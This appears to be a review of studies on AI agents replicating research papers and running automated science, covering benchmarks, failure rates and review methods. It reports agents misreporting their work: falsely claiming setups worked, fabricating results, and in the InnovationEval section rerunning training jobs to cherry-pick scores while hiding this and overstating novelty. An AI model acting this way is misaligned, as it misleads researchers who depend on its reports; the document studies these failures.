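Most agents could install software that detected the GPU, but then failed to run the program in about half the repositories. In sapiens, a repository from Facebook's research group, two agents each installed more than 11 gigabytes of software, but both failed because the compiled part of one package, mmcv, was missing. The package appeared to be installed, but the program needed a version compiled to match the machine-learning and GPU software.

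Agents could have caught many of these errors by running the program once before they stopped. Instead, they often treated a clean installation log as proof of success. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly reported 20 capabilities as working. Codex made only four such claims, mainly because it left uncertain entries blank.

Setup problems therefore remain a major cause of lost results for GPU-heavy repositories, at least for these agents, which use models from 2025. They are a minor cause for small, well-maintained repositories when a strong model has a suitable scaffold.

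### Why success does not carry over to new code

When a paper's authors supply working code, they have already made the scientific decisions. The agent has to get that code running without changing the method, and many of its mistakes produce an error message. An agent that writes its own code can avoid old package versions, so setup may be easier. But its scientific mistakes may produce no error message, as happened on PRBench.

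In Nadgir and colleagues' logs, agents did better when they kept the original code. They succeeded in 95.2% of 269 cases when they diagnosed a fault and fixed it directly, but in only 67.8% of 59 cases when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it. The difference was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches (96% against 68%). Some of the difference may arise because agents resort to rewriting when a run is already going badly.

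In one of these tasks, a drug-sensitivity analysis in R, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could not compile a package, so it wrote its own version of the analysis, prepared the data differently and reported a wrong value. The same model in another scaffold, OpenCode, resolved the version conflicts, ran the original code and got the right answer. A setup problem can thus lead to a wrong value, and readers can't identify the cause from the value alone. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when agents translated social-science code into Python. Translation avoided some installation failures but could lose information and produce incorrect outputs.

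Salunkhe and colleagues compared how well agents did with and without supplied code on 100 of the NeurIPS papers. An agent receives the paper, whatever its authors released and a GPU budget, and must reproduce one chosen result. The best agent in each group reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. The groups contain different papers, so the papers without code may also be harder for other reasons. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and all four ran in a very simple scaffold, so the strongest systems could score higher.

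Even with everything supplied, 41% is far below the scores on CORE-Bench. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the files were available but did not select papers whose code was known to give the published result. In a 2022 reproducibility challenge that Siegel and colleagues analyzed, human volunteers could completely reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers with code and data. But the agents also gave up early, using only 29% of their GPU budget on average in failed attempts. Their most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

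## Does coding one missing piece predict replicating a whole paper?

The agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested did best when they had a paper's code and worst when they had to write all of it. Several benchmarks fall between these extremes, requiring an agent to restore one function, or one contribution, deleted from a working repository.

A good score on coding one missing piece only weakly predicts success at replicating a whole paper. In 2025, the best agents restored about a third of the single functions removed from four machine-learning repositories. They succeeded less than a tenth of the time when two functions were missing, and most of them almost never succeeded when five were missing.

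### What the remaining code supplies

A deletion test usually supplies five things for free:

- code that loads the data in the right format
- the older methods that the new one has to beat
- scripts that run the evaluation and calculate the metric
- an environment in which all of this already works
- a clear target, since the rest of the program fixes what the missing code must take in and return

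An agent that starts from an empty folder, as on PaperBench, has to produce or work out all five. An error in any of them can spoil the result even if the agent codes the paper's method perfectly.

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) remove functions from the code of language-research papers. AutoExperiment, introduced in *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025), removes between one and five functions at a time. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deletes a paper's whole contribution and asks agents to do better than the paper's authors. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes this group, which also includes ResearchCodeBench (2025), as supplying most of a reference implementation with parts masked out.

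| Test | Tasks | What is missing | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciReplicate-Bench, by Xiang and colleagues | 100, from 36 papers | One function | The output is right on all ten test cases |
| LMR-Bench, by Yan and colleagues | 28, from 23 papers | One or more functions | The output is right on every test case (about three per task) |
| AutoExperiment, by Kim and colleagues | 85 functions, from four papers | One to five functions | Every experiment gives a result within 5% of the original code's |
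| FrontierCS 2, by Mang and colleagues | 48, of which 15 concern machine learning or its software | The paper's contribution | The new code meets a threshold set from the authors' code on every metric and workload |

### Understanding a method and coding it

SciReplicate-Bench scores an agent's understanding of an algorithm separately from its code. The agent writes code from a paper's description of the algorithm and must label each step with a comment. GPT-4o matches these steps to those in an annotated reference solution, and a program checks whether data passes between the steps in the same way. The understanding score is the share of steps and data links that match, with more weight for complex ones.

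Xiang and colleagues tested each model with and without tools. The tools let a model search the paper, its references, the repository and the web, and run its own code. All scores are in percent.

| Model | Understanding, no tools | Understanding, with tools | Working code, no tools | Working code, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.9 | 79.4 | 7.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 80.8 | 4.0 | 27.0 |
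| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 3.0 | 22.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 72.3 | 81.0 | 7.0 | 16.0 |

With tools, o3-mini at high effort had the best understanding score of the eight model settings tested but the worst score for working code. Xiang and colleagues found that reasoning models such as o3-mini seldom looked at the rest of the repository, so they got little help from the surrounding code. These models opened files 25 times on average over the whole benchmark, compared with 210 times for the other models.

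Part of the gap between the scores for understanding and for working code comes from how they are scored. The understanding score gives partial credit, while the code fails if even one of its ten outputs is wrong. An agent could also match many of the reference steps by restating the paper's description in its comments.

Some failures came from omissions and errors in the papers. Xiang and colleagues compared each description with the paper's code and listed what was missing or wrong, such as a batch size, a safeguard against dividing by zero or a rule for splitting the data. Given this list, DeepSeek-V3 produced working code for 47% of tasks instead of 22%. GPT-4o mini and o3-mini at low effort gained only four or five percentage points.

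Yan and colleagues found a smaller drop on LMR-Bench. Human graders judged that their best agent, o4-mini in the OpenHands scaffold, had sound logic on 17 of 28 tasks and fully correct code on 11. It passed the automatic tests on 10.

They attribute 43% of their agents' errors to incomplete comprehension, meaning that the agent grasped the general idea but omitted details the paper only implied, such as a stopping rule or the starting values of parameters. This is consistent with the high understanding scores on SciReplicate-Bench. Both benchmarks suggest that models usually get the outline of a method right and fail because of missed details.

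### From one missing function to five

AutoExperiment comes closest to measuring how agents' success changes as more of the code is missing. Kim and colleagues chose four papers whose results other researchers had already replicated, and checked that the original code still gave the published results. They then removed functions that the experiments needed, which averaged 26 lines each. The agent receives the remaining code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results deleted. It must write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results within 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 of model fees.

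The last column below shows the one-function pass rate squared, which is the pass rate we would expect with two functions missing if an agent restored each one independently.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Two missing, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

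Independent errors would explain most of the drop. With two functions missing, the four models had 28 successes in total, compared with about 41 expected if errors were independent. The extra loss could come from the fixed limits, since agents had to write more code and run more experiments (8.7 per task instead of 6.1) in the same 30 minutes. Pass rates kept falling as Kim and colleagues removed more functions, and were close to zero for most models when five were missing.

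The later part of the curve is harder to interpret because the mix of papers changes. One paper, on guiding models with explanations, supplies 33 of the 85 functions, or 39%. Repositories with more functions allow many more combinations, so this paper accounts for 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible sets of five. Kim and colleagues drew up to 100 random sets of each size. Unless they balanced the papers, the five-function result mostly reflects one repository.

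#### Trying again

Kim and colleagues also measured Pass@5, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts. With one function missing, GPT-4o solved 35.3% of tasks in a single attempt (Pass@1) and 48.2% within five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31.8% in a single attempt and 42.2% within five.

GPT-4o failed all five attempts on about half of the functions. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every attempt, it would have solved 89% of them within five attempts. An agent replicating a whole paper has to write the hard functions too. Extra attempts also help only if someone can tell which one is correct, and a model choosing among its own attempts got only part of the gain.

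#### Debugging

Kim and colleagues compared interactive agents against a fixed pipeline that finds relevant passages and code, writes the function once and runs the experiment. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks in the pipeline and 35.3% when it could choose its own actions. For o3-mini, the rates were 27.8% and 33.3%. These percentages fit a set of about 36 tasks, so o3-mini's gain would be only two tasks.

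The interactive agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. Debugging got the code running in 29.1% of runs and produced correct code in 18.6%, so about a third of the repaired programs still gave a wrong result.

#### Working without the paper

With one function missing, GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%). The rest of the code often showed what the function had to do, and agents tended to imitate the surrounding code. Without the paper, performance fell faster as more functions were removed, and it reached zero when four were missing. A one-function test therefore measures how well an agent can infer code from its surroundings, and is a poor measure of how well it can turn a paper's text into an experiment.

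### Deleting the whole contribution

FrontierCS 2 removes more code and tests much newer models. One of its tasks uses SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up video generation by computing some parts of a slow step exactly and estimating the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the code that chooses which parts to compute exactly, computes them and estimates the others, but left the calls to it in place. The agent has five hours to write a replacement.

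During that time it can submit versions to a separate judge, which scores them on a set of development workloads. The agent has no internet access and cannot see the authors' code or the final tests. It must choose one version as its final entry. To pass on SVG-EAR, that version must run in at most 0.96 times the runtime of the authors' code on every video clip and keep three measures of image quality within narrow limits.

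Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). The other 11 agents each passed fewer than half, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Each agent attempted each task only once, so random variation alone could move Opus 5.5's pass rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

The pass rule is strict. Most runs that beat the authors' code on the combined score still missed a threshold on some metric or workload. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra's entry generated every clip faster, and its videos were, on average, closer to the full computation's output. It failed because image quality fell outside the limits on two clips.

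An agent passes by improving on the paper's code by the chosen measures, which it can do without replicating the paper's method. In a task about looking up database entries privately, Muse Wonder 1.0 shortened every reply by using a technique from disk arrays, which use it to rebuild failed disks. This is good engineering, and perhaps good research, but it doesn't replicate the paper's method. The measures can also miss something the original code could do. Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest circuit for scheduling network packets, but its design cannot handle priority queues as large as those the original was built for.

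The 58% is therefore evidence that a 2026 agent can often write a strong component inside someone else's working system. It is weaker evidence about machine-learning papers, because two-thirds of the tasks come from other fields, such as databases and cryptography.

### Why do agents do worse on whole papers?

Three models with similar scores on coding one missing function had very different scores on replicating whole papers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini all scored between 31% and 36% on AutoExperiment. On PaperBench, in the simpler of the two scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 35% of the required code right, while the other two got less than 10%. Early stopping explains some of this difference, since it hurt o3-mini on PaperBench and matters less when the task is only 26 lines of code. The benchmarks also used different scaffolds, so results from three models are weak evidence, but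 they don't suggest that the shorter test predicts the longer one.

Agents may score low on whole papers because there are more places to fail. The AutoExperiment repositories contain about 21 removable functions each. An agent that restored each one 90% of the time, independently, would get all 21 right only 11% of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to restore each one about 97% of the time. The drop from one missing function to two fits this explanation well, because the papers, tools and grading rule stayed the same and the pass rate fell roughly as much as expected from multiplying the success rates for each function.

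Having more results to match cannot fully explain why agents score lower on whole papers. Salunkhe and colleagues always asked for a single result, yet the success rate of their strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 41% with everything supplied to 12% on the papers without code.

The other explanation, which Falck and colleagues also raise, is that agents working on whole papers lack a score to guide them, unlike agents in a Kaggle competition. Agents on FrontierCS 2 get such a score, while agents on PaperBench get only error messages from their own code.

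The debugging results show that feedback helps. But feedback cannot explain the sharp drop in success from one missing function to two, because AutoExperiment agents had error messages and no target numbers in both cases. FrontierCS 2's higher pass rates are also inconclusive, because its models are more than a year newer and its tasks are different.

Agents also neglect feedback they could get. Of the 63 runs in which Salunkhe and colleagues found an unchecked method, 38 were among the 132 runs on papers without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the new component against a figure in the paper before spending computing time on it. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes instructions and checks that make this step compulsory. An agent cannot mark a result as matched until it has recorded a successful run, the origin of the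 number and a comparison with the paper.

The evidence is stronger for the explanation that there are more places to fail, mainly because AutoExperiment varies the number of missing functions directly. No comparable experiment varies the feedback while holding the task fixed. FrontierCS 2 would be a convenient place to run one, by withholding the development score from half of the runs. Its current rules vary the amount of feedback, but the subject changes too. Eight of the nine machine-learning tasks allow only three to eight scored submissions, while most tasks in other fields allow 100.

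### What a controlled comparison would need

A proper test would use the same papers, target results and agents throughout, and vary only how much code is missing. Each paper would appear in several versions: complete, with one function removed, with the whole contribution removed, with only the data and environment left, and with only the text. Each larger deletion should include the smaller ones, so that differences in score could not come from removing an easier or harder function. Time and money limits would have to increase with the amount of work. Researchers would also need several runs per version, and a second set of runs in which the agent learns whether its numbers are right.

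A few studies have run parts of this design:

- AutoExperiment varies the missing code within the same four papers, but it stops at five functions and the mix of papers shifts.
- *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex five levels of material for one social-science paper. With the original analysis code, both matched every number exactly. With a description of the statistical model but no code, they matched the published odds ratios (a measure of association) only 17.2% and 58.1% of the time. They still got the direction and statistical significance of the effects right more than 90% of the time.
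- *ReproBAIT* (2026) asks agents to rebuild AI tools for biology from either the abstract or the full paper, and compares the results for open-source tools with those of the original training code.
- *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) ran paired agents on the same 15 papers. One had the paper and its repository, and scored 57.4%. The other had a structured record of the research and scored 64.4%.

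In the social-science result, a missing script ruined most exact matches but left the main finding largely intact, so the answer could depend heavily on the pass mark. The paired runs show that a comparison on the same papers is practical, although they varied the form of the documentation and not the amount of missing code. No published study appears to have tested agents on the same machine-learning papers while increasing the amount of missing code from one function to all of the code.

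## Do automated-scientist systems turn good ideas into sound results?

An automated-scientist system has to find its own idea, test it and write the paper, whereas an agent that replicates a paper starts from an idea that has already worked. Some automated-scientist systems do this for less than $15 a paper. Their ideas and manuscripts often score well with reviewers who see only the text, but many of the experiments are flawed. In a 2026 test of three coding agents, about 38% of 117 papers misreported their own results or methods, and none was good enough for a leading conference.

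### From an idea to a paper

The best-known system is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) divides the system's work into four stages: generating ideas, running experiments, analyzing the results and writing the manuscript.

The first version needs more help than this list suggests. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), who tested it for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, had expected to give it only a prompt. In fact, a user must also supply a working experiment script, a script that draws charts and a few "seed" ideas. The system then works as follows:

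1. A language model proposes new ideas and searches an academic database for each one. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.
2. A coding assistant called Aider edits the user's script to test the idea, in up to five rounds.
3. The model draws charts of the results and writes a paper in a standard format.
4. A reviewer agent reads the text of the paper, scores it and recommends acceptance or rejection.

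Version 2 followed in 2025. It replaced the fixed sequence with a tree search, which branches into different versions of an experiment (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*). It also runs experiments in parallel and uses a model that can read images to improve the figures.

Other developers have built similar systems on a larger scale. FARS, from the company Analemma, ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers, according to Kong and colleagues. It cost about $104,000.

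### What one accepted paper shows

Sakana's team sent three of the system's papers to peer review, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Zhang and colleagues call that paper the first written entirely by an AI system to pass peer review at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference. Sakana's team published results from the upgraded system in *Nature* in March 2026.

The acceptance shows that the system can turn an idea into a manuscript that reviewers find good enough for a workshop, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. If the three papers were a random sample of the system's output, one success would be compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%. The sample may also not have been random. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) note in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that developers of such systems occasionally submit cherry-picked examples to peer review.

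A paper's acceptance also doesn't show that its results are correct, since reviewers mostly judge the manuscript and seldom rerun the code. *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese reprint of a Nature Portfolio article, reports that Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argues peer review is an unreliable test of quality, especially for AI research.

### An outside test of the first AI Scientist

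Beel and colleagues asked the first AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, to find ways of making recommender systems use less energy. They gave it two seed ideas and a simple algorithm that predicts film ratings, and the system added ten more ideas. It labeled all 12 novel, although several were well known, including micro-batching, which means training a model on a few examples at a time.

Coding errors stopped five of the 12 experiments (42%). The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. At most three of the 12 ideas therefore led to a paper with correct numbers.

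Some of the experiments that ran also had a flawed design. One seed idea was to save energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five splits but used two every time. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, which made the new method look more accurate. Beel and colleagues point out that the new method can save energy but cannot improve accuracy. Another paper presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in efficiency, even though memory use had gone up.

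The system's reviewer agent recommended rejecting all seven papers but overlooked the most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that conference reviewers had accepted, so researchers can't use it to pick out the few sound papers.

The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, plus about 3.5 hours of human work per paper. Even a low success rate could be useful at that price if someone had a quick way to identify the successes. At present, a person has to check the code and the numbers, which takes much longer than generating another paper.

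The test was small and covered one dataset, one topic and a 2024 model. Its error rates are a poor guide to newer systems, but later tests with stronger models found some of the same faults.

### High marks for ideas, low marks for experiments

*MLR-Bench* tests each stage separately. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took 201 topics from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences and had two language models grade the agents' output. These are the average overall scores, out of 10:

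| Stage | Tasks | What they tested | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 201 | Six models | 7.7 to 8.1 |
| Research proposals | 201 | Six models | 7.5 to 8.2 |
| Experiments | 10 | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No higher than 7.0 from either judge |
| Writing | 10 | Three models | 5.9 to 6.6 |

The drop of one or two points from ideas to experiments greatly understates the problem. Chen and colleagues found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. Often, the agents' code had failed to run and they used made-up or unchecked numbers instead. If the 80% refers to the ten experiment tasks, eight failed, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

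The low writing scores may partly reflect the same failures. The models in *MLR-Bench* had to write up whatever the experiments had produced, unlike those in ResearchFlow-Eval's stagewise runs, and a paper about invalid results can't be sound even if it is well written.

The idea scores are also hard to interpret because Ministral-8B, a small model, averaged 7.7, less than half a point below the best models. Its ideas may really be nearly as good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good ideas from ones that merely sounded good, and the only way to find out is to carry out the ideas.

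### When experts carried out the ideas

Si and colleagues did this with 43 ideas, 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts rated the AI ideas higher on average. All 43 proposed new prompting techniques (ways of wording or structuring instructions to a language model) that one person could test within three months.

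People carried out all the experiments. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, who had written an average of about 15 papers each, and let them choose their preferred topics. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each researcher an idea from those topics, without revealing whether it came from a person or an AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset or the comparison methods, but not the core idea. Si and colleagues dropped one further project because its idea was too vague to carry out without inventing the method.

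Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table compares their scores with those the same ideas received before anyone tested them. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
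| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each of the four measures, significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The human ideas' scores barely changed, apart from a 0.6-point drop in their overall score.

It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse. They scored lower on every measure after execution, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. Some were significant when each review counted separately, but that analysis treats the four or five reviews of each project as independent evidence, so the first analysis is more trustworthy.

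The scores fell mainly because the reviewers had more to judge. Before execution, they often had to assume that a method would work. Afterwards, they could see the results and notice missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One reviewer gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it did little better than simply asking the model to be empathetic.

Si and colleagues checked other explanations. They had replaced the human evaluation proposed in six AI ideas with automatic scoring to save time and money, but excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions. The people working on AI ideas also spent less time than those working on human ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers rated code quality the same for both groups and the code's faithfulness to the original idea almost the same.

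Because people did the coding, the study measures the quality of the ideas, not how well agents run experiments. Its results suggest that ratings given before execution exaggerate how good AI ideas are, which makes the high idea scores in *MLR-Bench* less impressive. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which suggests that an automated system won't reliably succeed just by picking its highest-rated ideas.

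But the tested AI ideas were not clearly worse than the experts', so weak ideas alone are unlikely to explain why automated systems produce so many unsound papers. This inference is tentative because the study covered only prompting techniques and a 2024 model.

### Checking the code behind the paper

Zhang and colleagues examined the experiments themselves. In their setup, ResearchArena, three general-purpose coding agents were given only short guidelines and had to choose an idea, run the experiments, write a paper and revise their work at each stage. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, for a total of 117.

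An automated reviewer from Stanford first scored each manuscript without seeing the code. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results. Finally, pairs of human researchers checked each paper.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
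|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or methods misreported | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

The first two rows don't isolate the effect of seeing the code, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. Zhang and colleagues also didn't give any human papers the second kind of review, so nobody knows how far those scores would have fallen. The manual checks are better evidence, since checking whether a number in a paper matches the results file takes little judgment.

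These checks revealed three kinds of failure:

- **Fabricated results.** The paper reports numbers that don't match the output, or describes methods that the code doesn't contain. Kimi Code sometimes invented results outright or reported comparisons that it had never run. This category also includes settings that differ between the paper and the code, so some cases may be careless errors.
- **Underpowered experiments.** The tests are too limited to support a conclusion, for example because they use one small dataset or a single run where chance could affect the result.
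- **Plan/execution mismatch.** The agent leaves out part of the experiment it planned, such as a comparison with an older method.

The agents failed in different ways. Codex planned the fewest experiments and reported them most accurately, but often presented its work as a small pilot study. An agent can therefore report its results accurately and still produce weak research because it tested too little. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on each paper (about four hours, compared with 13 for Claude Code).

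The automated Stanford reviewer was poor at detecting these problems. Human reviewers had scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, but the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. It also gave higher scores to polished work on familiar subjects. Codex's manuscripts scored 0.61 points higher on topics that required a GPU than on other topics, but this advantage disappeared once reviewers could see the code.

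Zhang and colleagues concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck. They had Codex repeat the eight topics that required a graphics processor on faster Nvidia H100 processors with a matched budget, and its average score with code fell from 4.51 to 4.26. This is good evidence that faster hardware alone doesn't help Codex, but weaker evidence about other agents, because Codex planned so few experiments. Kimi Code also left part of its computing budget unused, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped it much either.

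### Rediscovering a known improvement

Reviewers can disagree about a paper's quality, so researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, measured how much an agent could improve a language model. In their test, InnovationEval, the agent must find a new way to improve the model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agent's gain over a strong existing method with the gain from SDPO, a technique that human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

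The test used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper in training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from repeated runs, Sol's share of the gain fell to 15%. The remaining improvement seems to have come from copying older methods.

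Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training jobs and kept the best scores, and their logs show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both agents also exaggerated how new their methods were.

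This kind of selection can produce an apparent gain even when the method hasn't improved. Suppose the scores from identical training runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average. A fair comparison would give the old method ten runs as well, or average all ten runs of the new one.

Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training data also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short too, even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. The agents therefore struggled both to find a good idea and to make a known one work.

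InnovationEval covers just one human technique, and an agent might do better on another. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares 456 agent runs with 152 prominent ICLR papers and finds that agents often fail to make the same key decisions as the human researchers. A different decision isn't necessarily worse, though, so this is weaker evidence of failure than the lack of a performance gain.

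### Good engineering, poor judgment

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses another approach, which Kapoor's team calls a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors grade the result. They know the subject well and have more reason than a busy conference reviewer to check the work carefully.

The team tested a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 with two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. One task was to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each.

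Huxiu reports that the system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments within days without getting stuck on errors, and it caught its own fabrications. Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, it also didn't exploit loopholes in the task.

Even so, the original authors gave the two projects only 2 and 1 out of 6. The system settled on a hypothesis too early, and when its method failed, it kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little instead of going back. It also judged its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing credit unused.

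Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may prefer an approach that resembles their own. Some experts also think a more tightly controlled scaffold would solve part of the problem. Still, the system ran its experiments without much trouble, so its low grades probably came from choosing the wrong experiments and drawing poor conclusions.

### Where systems have made real gains

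Some automated systems have improved on existing methods. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that generated its own idea for cross-modal retrieval, or using one kind of data to search another, such as finding an image from a written description. The idea raised the average retrieval score from 32.84 to 34.69, a relative gain of about 6%. The system had five recorded problems during the evaluation, compared with 11 to 27 for rival systems.

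This result shows that a system can turn its own idea into a measured improvement, though one success doesn't show how often that happens. The system may have succeeded partly because it checks its measurements and can revise or stop an experiment when the evidence is poor. The shadow-evaluation system did not routinely do this.

Agents have also made gains on problems where a program can check the answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on FrontierCS 2. Si and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model found new, more efficient algorithms for multiplying matrices.

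Such gains are easier to trust than a better training score because anyone can check whether a matrix algorithm gives the right answer and count its operations. A new training method may look better by luck, so a researcher has to repeat the experiment, give the old method an equal chance and report the failed runs. The agents in InnovationEval used repeated runs to inflate their score instead of testing whether their gains were real.

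## What goes wrong in the logs of failed runs?

A low end-to-end score shows that a run failed but not why. To find the cause, researchers read the run's trajectory and sort its mistakes into a set of categories called a failure taxonomy. In studies from 2023 to 2026, agents increasingly recover from errors that stop a program. They more often miss mistakes that let the program finish, such as leaving out a comparison or dropping the method under test. The studies count failures too differently for anyone to calculate how much the mix of failures has changed.

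### How researchers sort failures

Making a taxonomy usually takes four steps:

1. Researchers read a sample of logs and write a short note on each mistake.
2. They group similar notes and give each group a label.
3. They merge labels that mean the same thing and define the ones that remain.
4. They label all the failures, ideally with two people working separately, and check how often the labels match.

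The raw share of matching labels exaggerates agreement, because two people will sometimes match by luck. Suppose each puts 70% of failures under "planning" and 30% under "execution". Even if they assigned the labels at random, they would agree on 58% of failures (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

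If the two people agreed on 80% of failures, kappa would be 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52. They would have achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Coders tend to agree less when a label requires judgment. In their survey of AI-scientist systems, Ding and colleagues found that two coders agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what its developers had released. Similarly, anyone can check a log for a failed installation, but experts may disagree about whether an experiment was badly designed.

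Logs can run to thousands of lines, so researchers now often use language models to help read them. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, considered this too unreliable and had people evaluate the logs. Kon and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures on EXP-Bench, and warn that some of their categories may overlap. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, had a model propose each label with evidence from the log, then checked the labels by hand. This should catch obvious errors, but people may be inclined to accept a label the model has already suggested.

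People can also misread an agent's work. One EXP-Bench task asked for a speech-recognition network with three convolutional layers. Kon and colleagues write that the agent built the network correctly, but the agent's code in their paper has a single linear layer, marked as a placeholder.

### Why the percentages can't be pooled

Wang and colleagues label each wrong or missing claim, so they would count five errors if an agent left out a control condition (the comparison that isolates the effect being measured) and got five claims wrong as a result. Researchers who label each failed run would count one error.

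Studies also differ in how they classify errors when one mistake leads to another. Wang and colleagues assign an error to the stage where it first arose, with instructions to look for planning errors before analysis errors. If an agent departed from the paper's method and then misread its own data, they would count the run as a planning failure, while someone who labeled the last mistake before the wrong answer would count it as an analysis failure.

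The tasks also affect which failures appear in the logs. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents working software so that installation problems would not obscure their research ability. Few installation failures could therefore appear in its logs, however poor the agents were at installing packages.

### What the EXP-Bench percentages mean

Kon and colleagues collected 3,238 observations about what had gone wrong, drawing on error messages and comparisons with the reference solutions. They then merged these observations into 361 types of failure. Five of the figures they highlight are:

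- missing essential components in the code: 39.71%
- errors in configuring the environment or its packages: 29.38%
- missing content in the conclusion: 26.18%
- script and file errors: 23.84%
- incomplete or misclassified design variables: 16.05%

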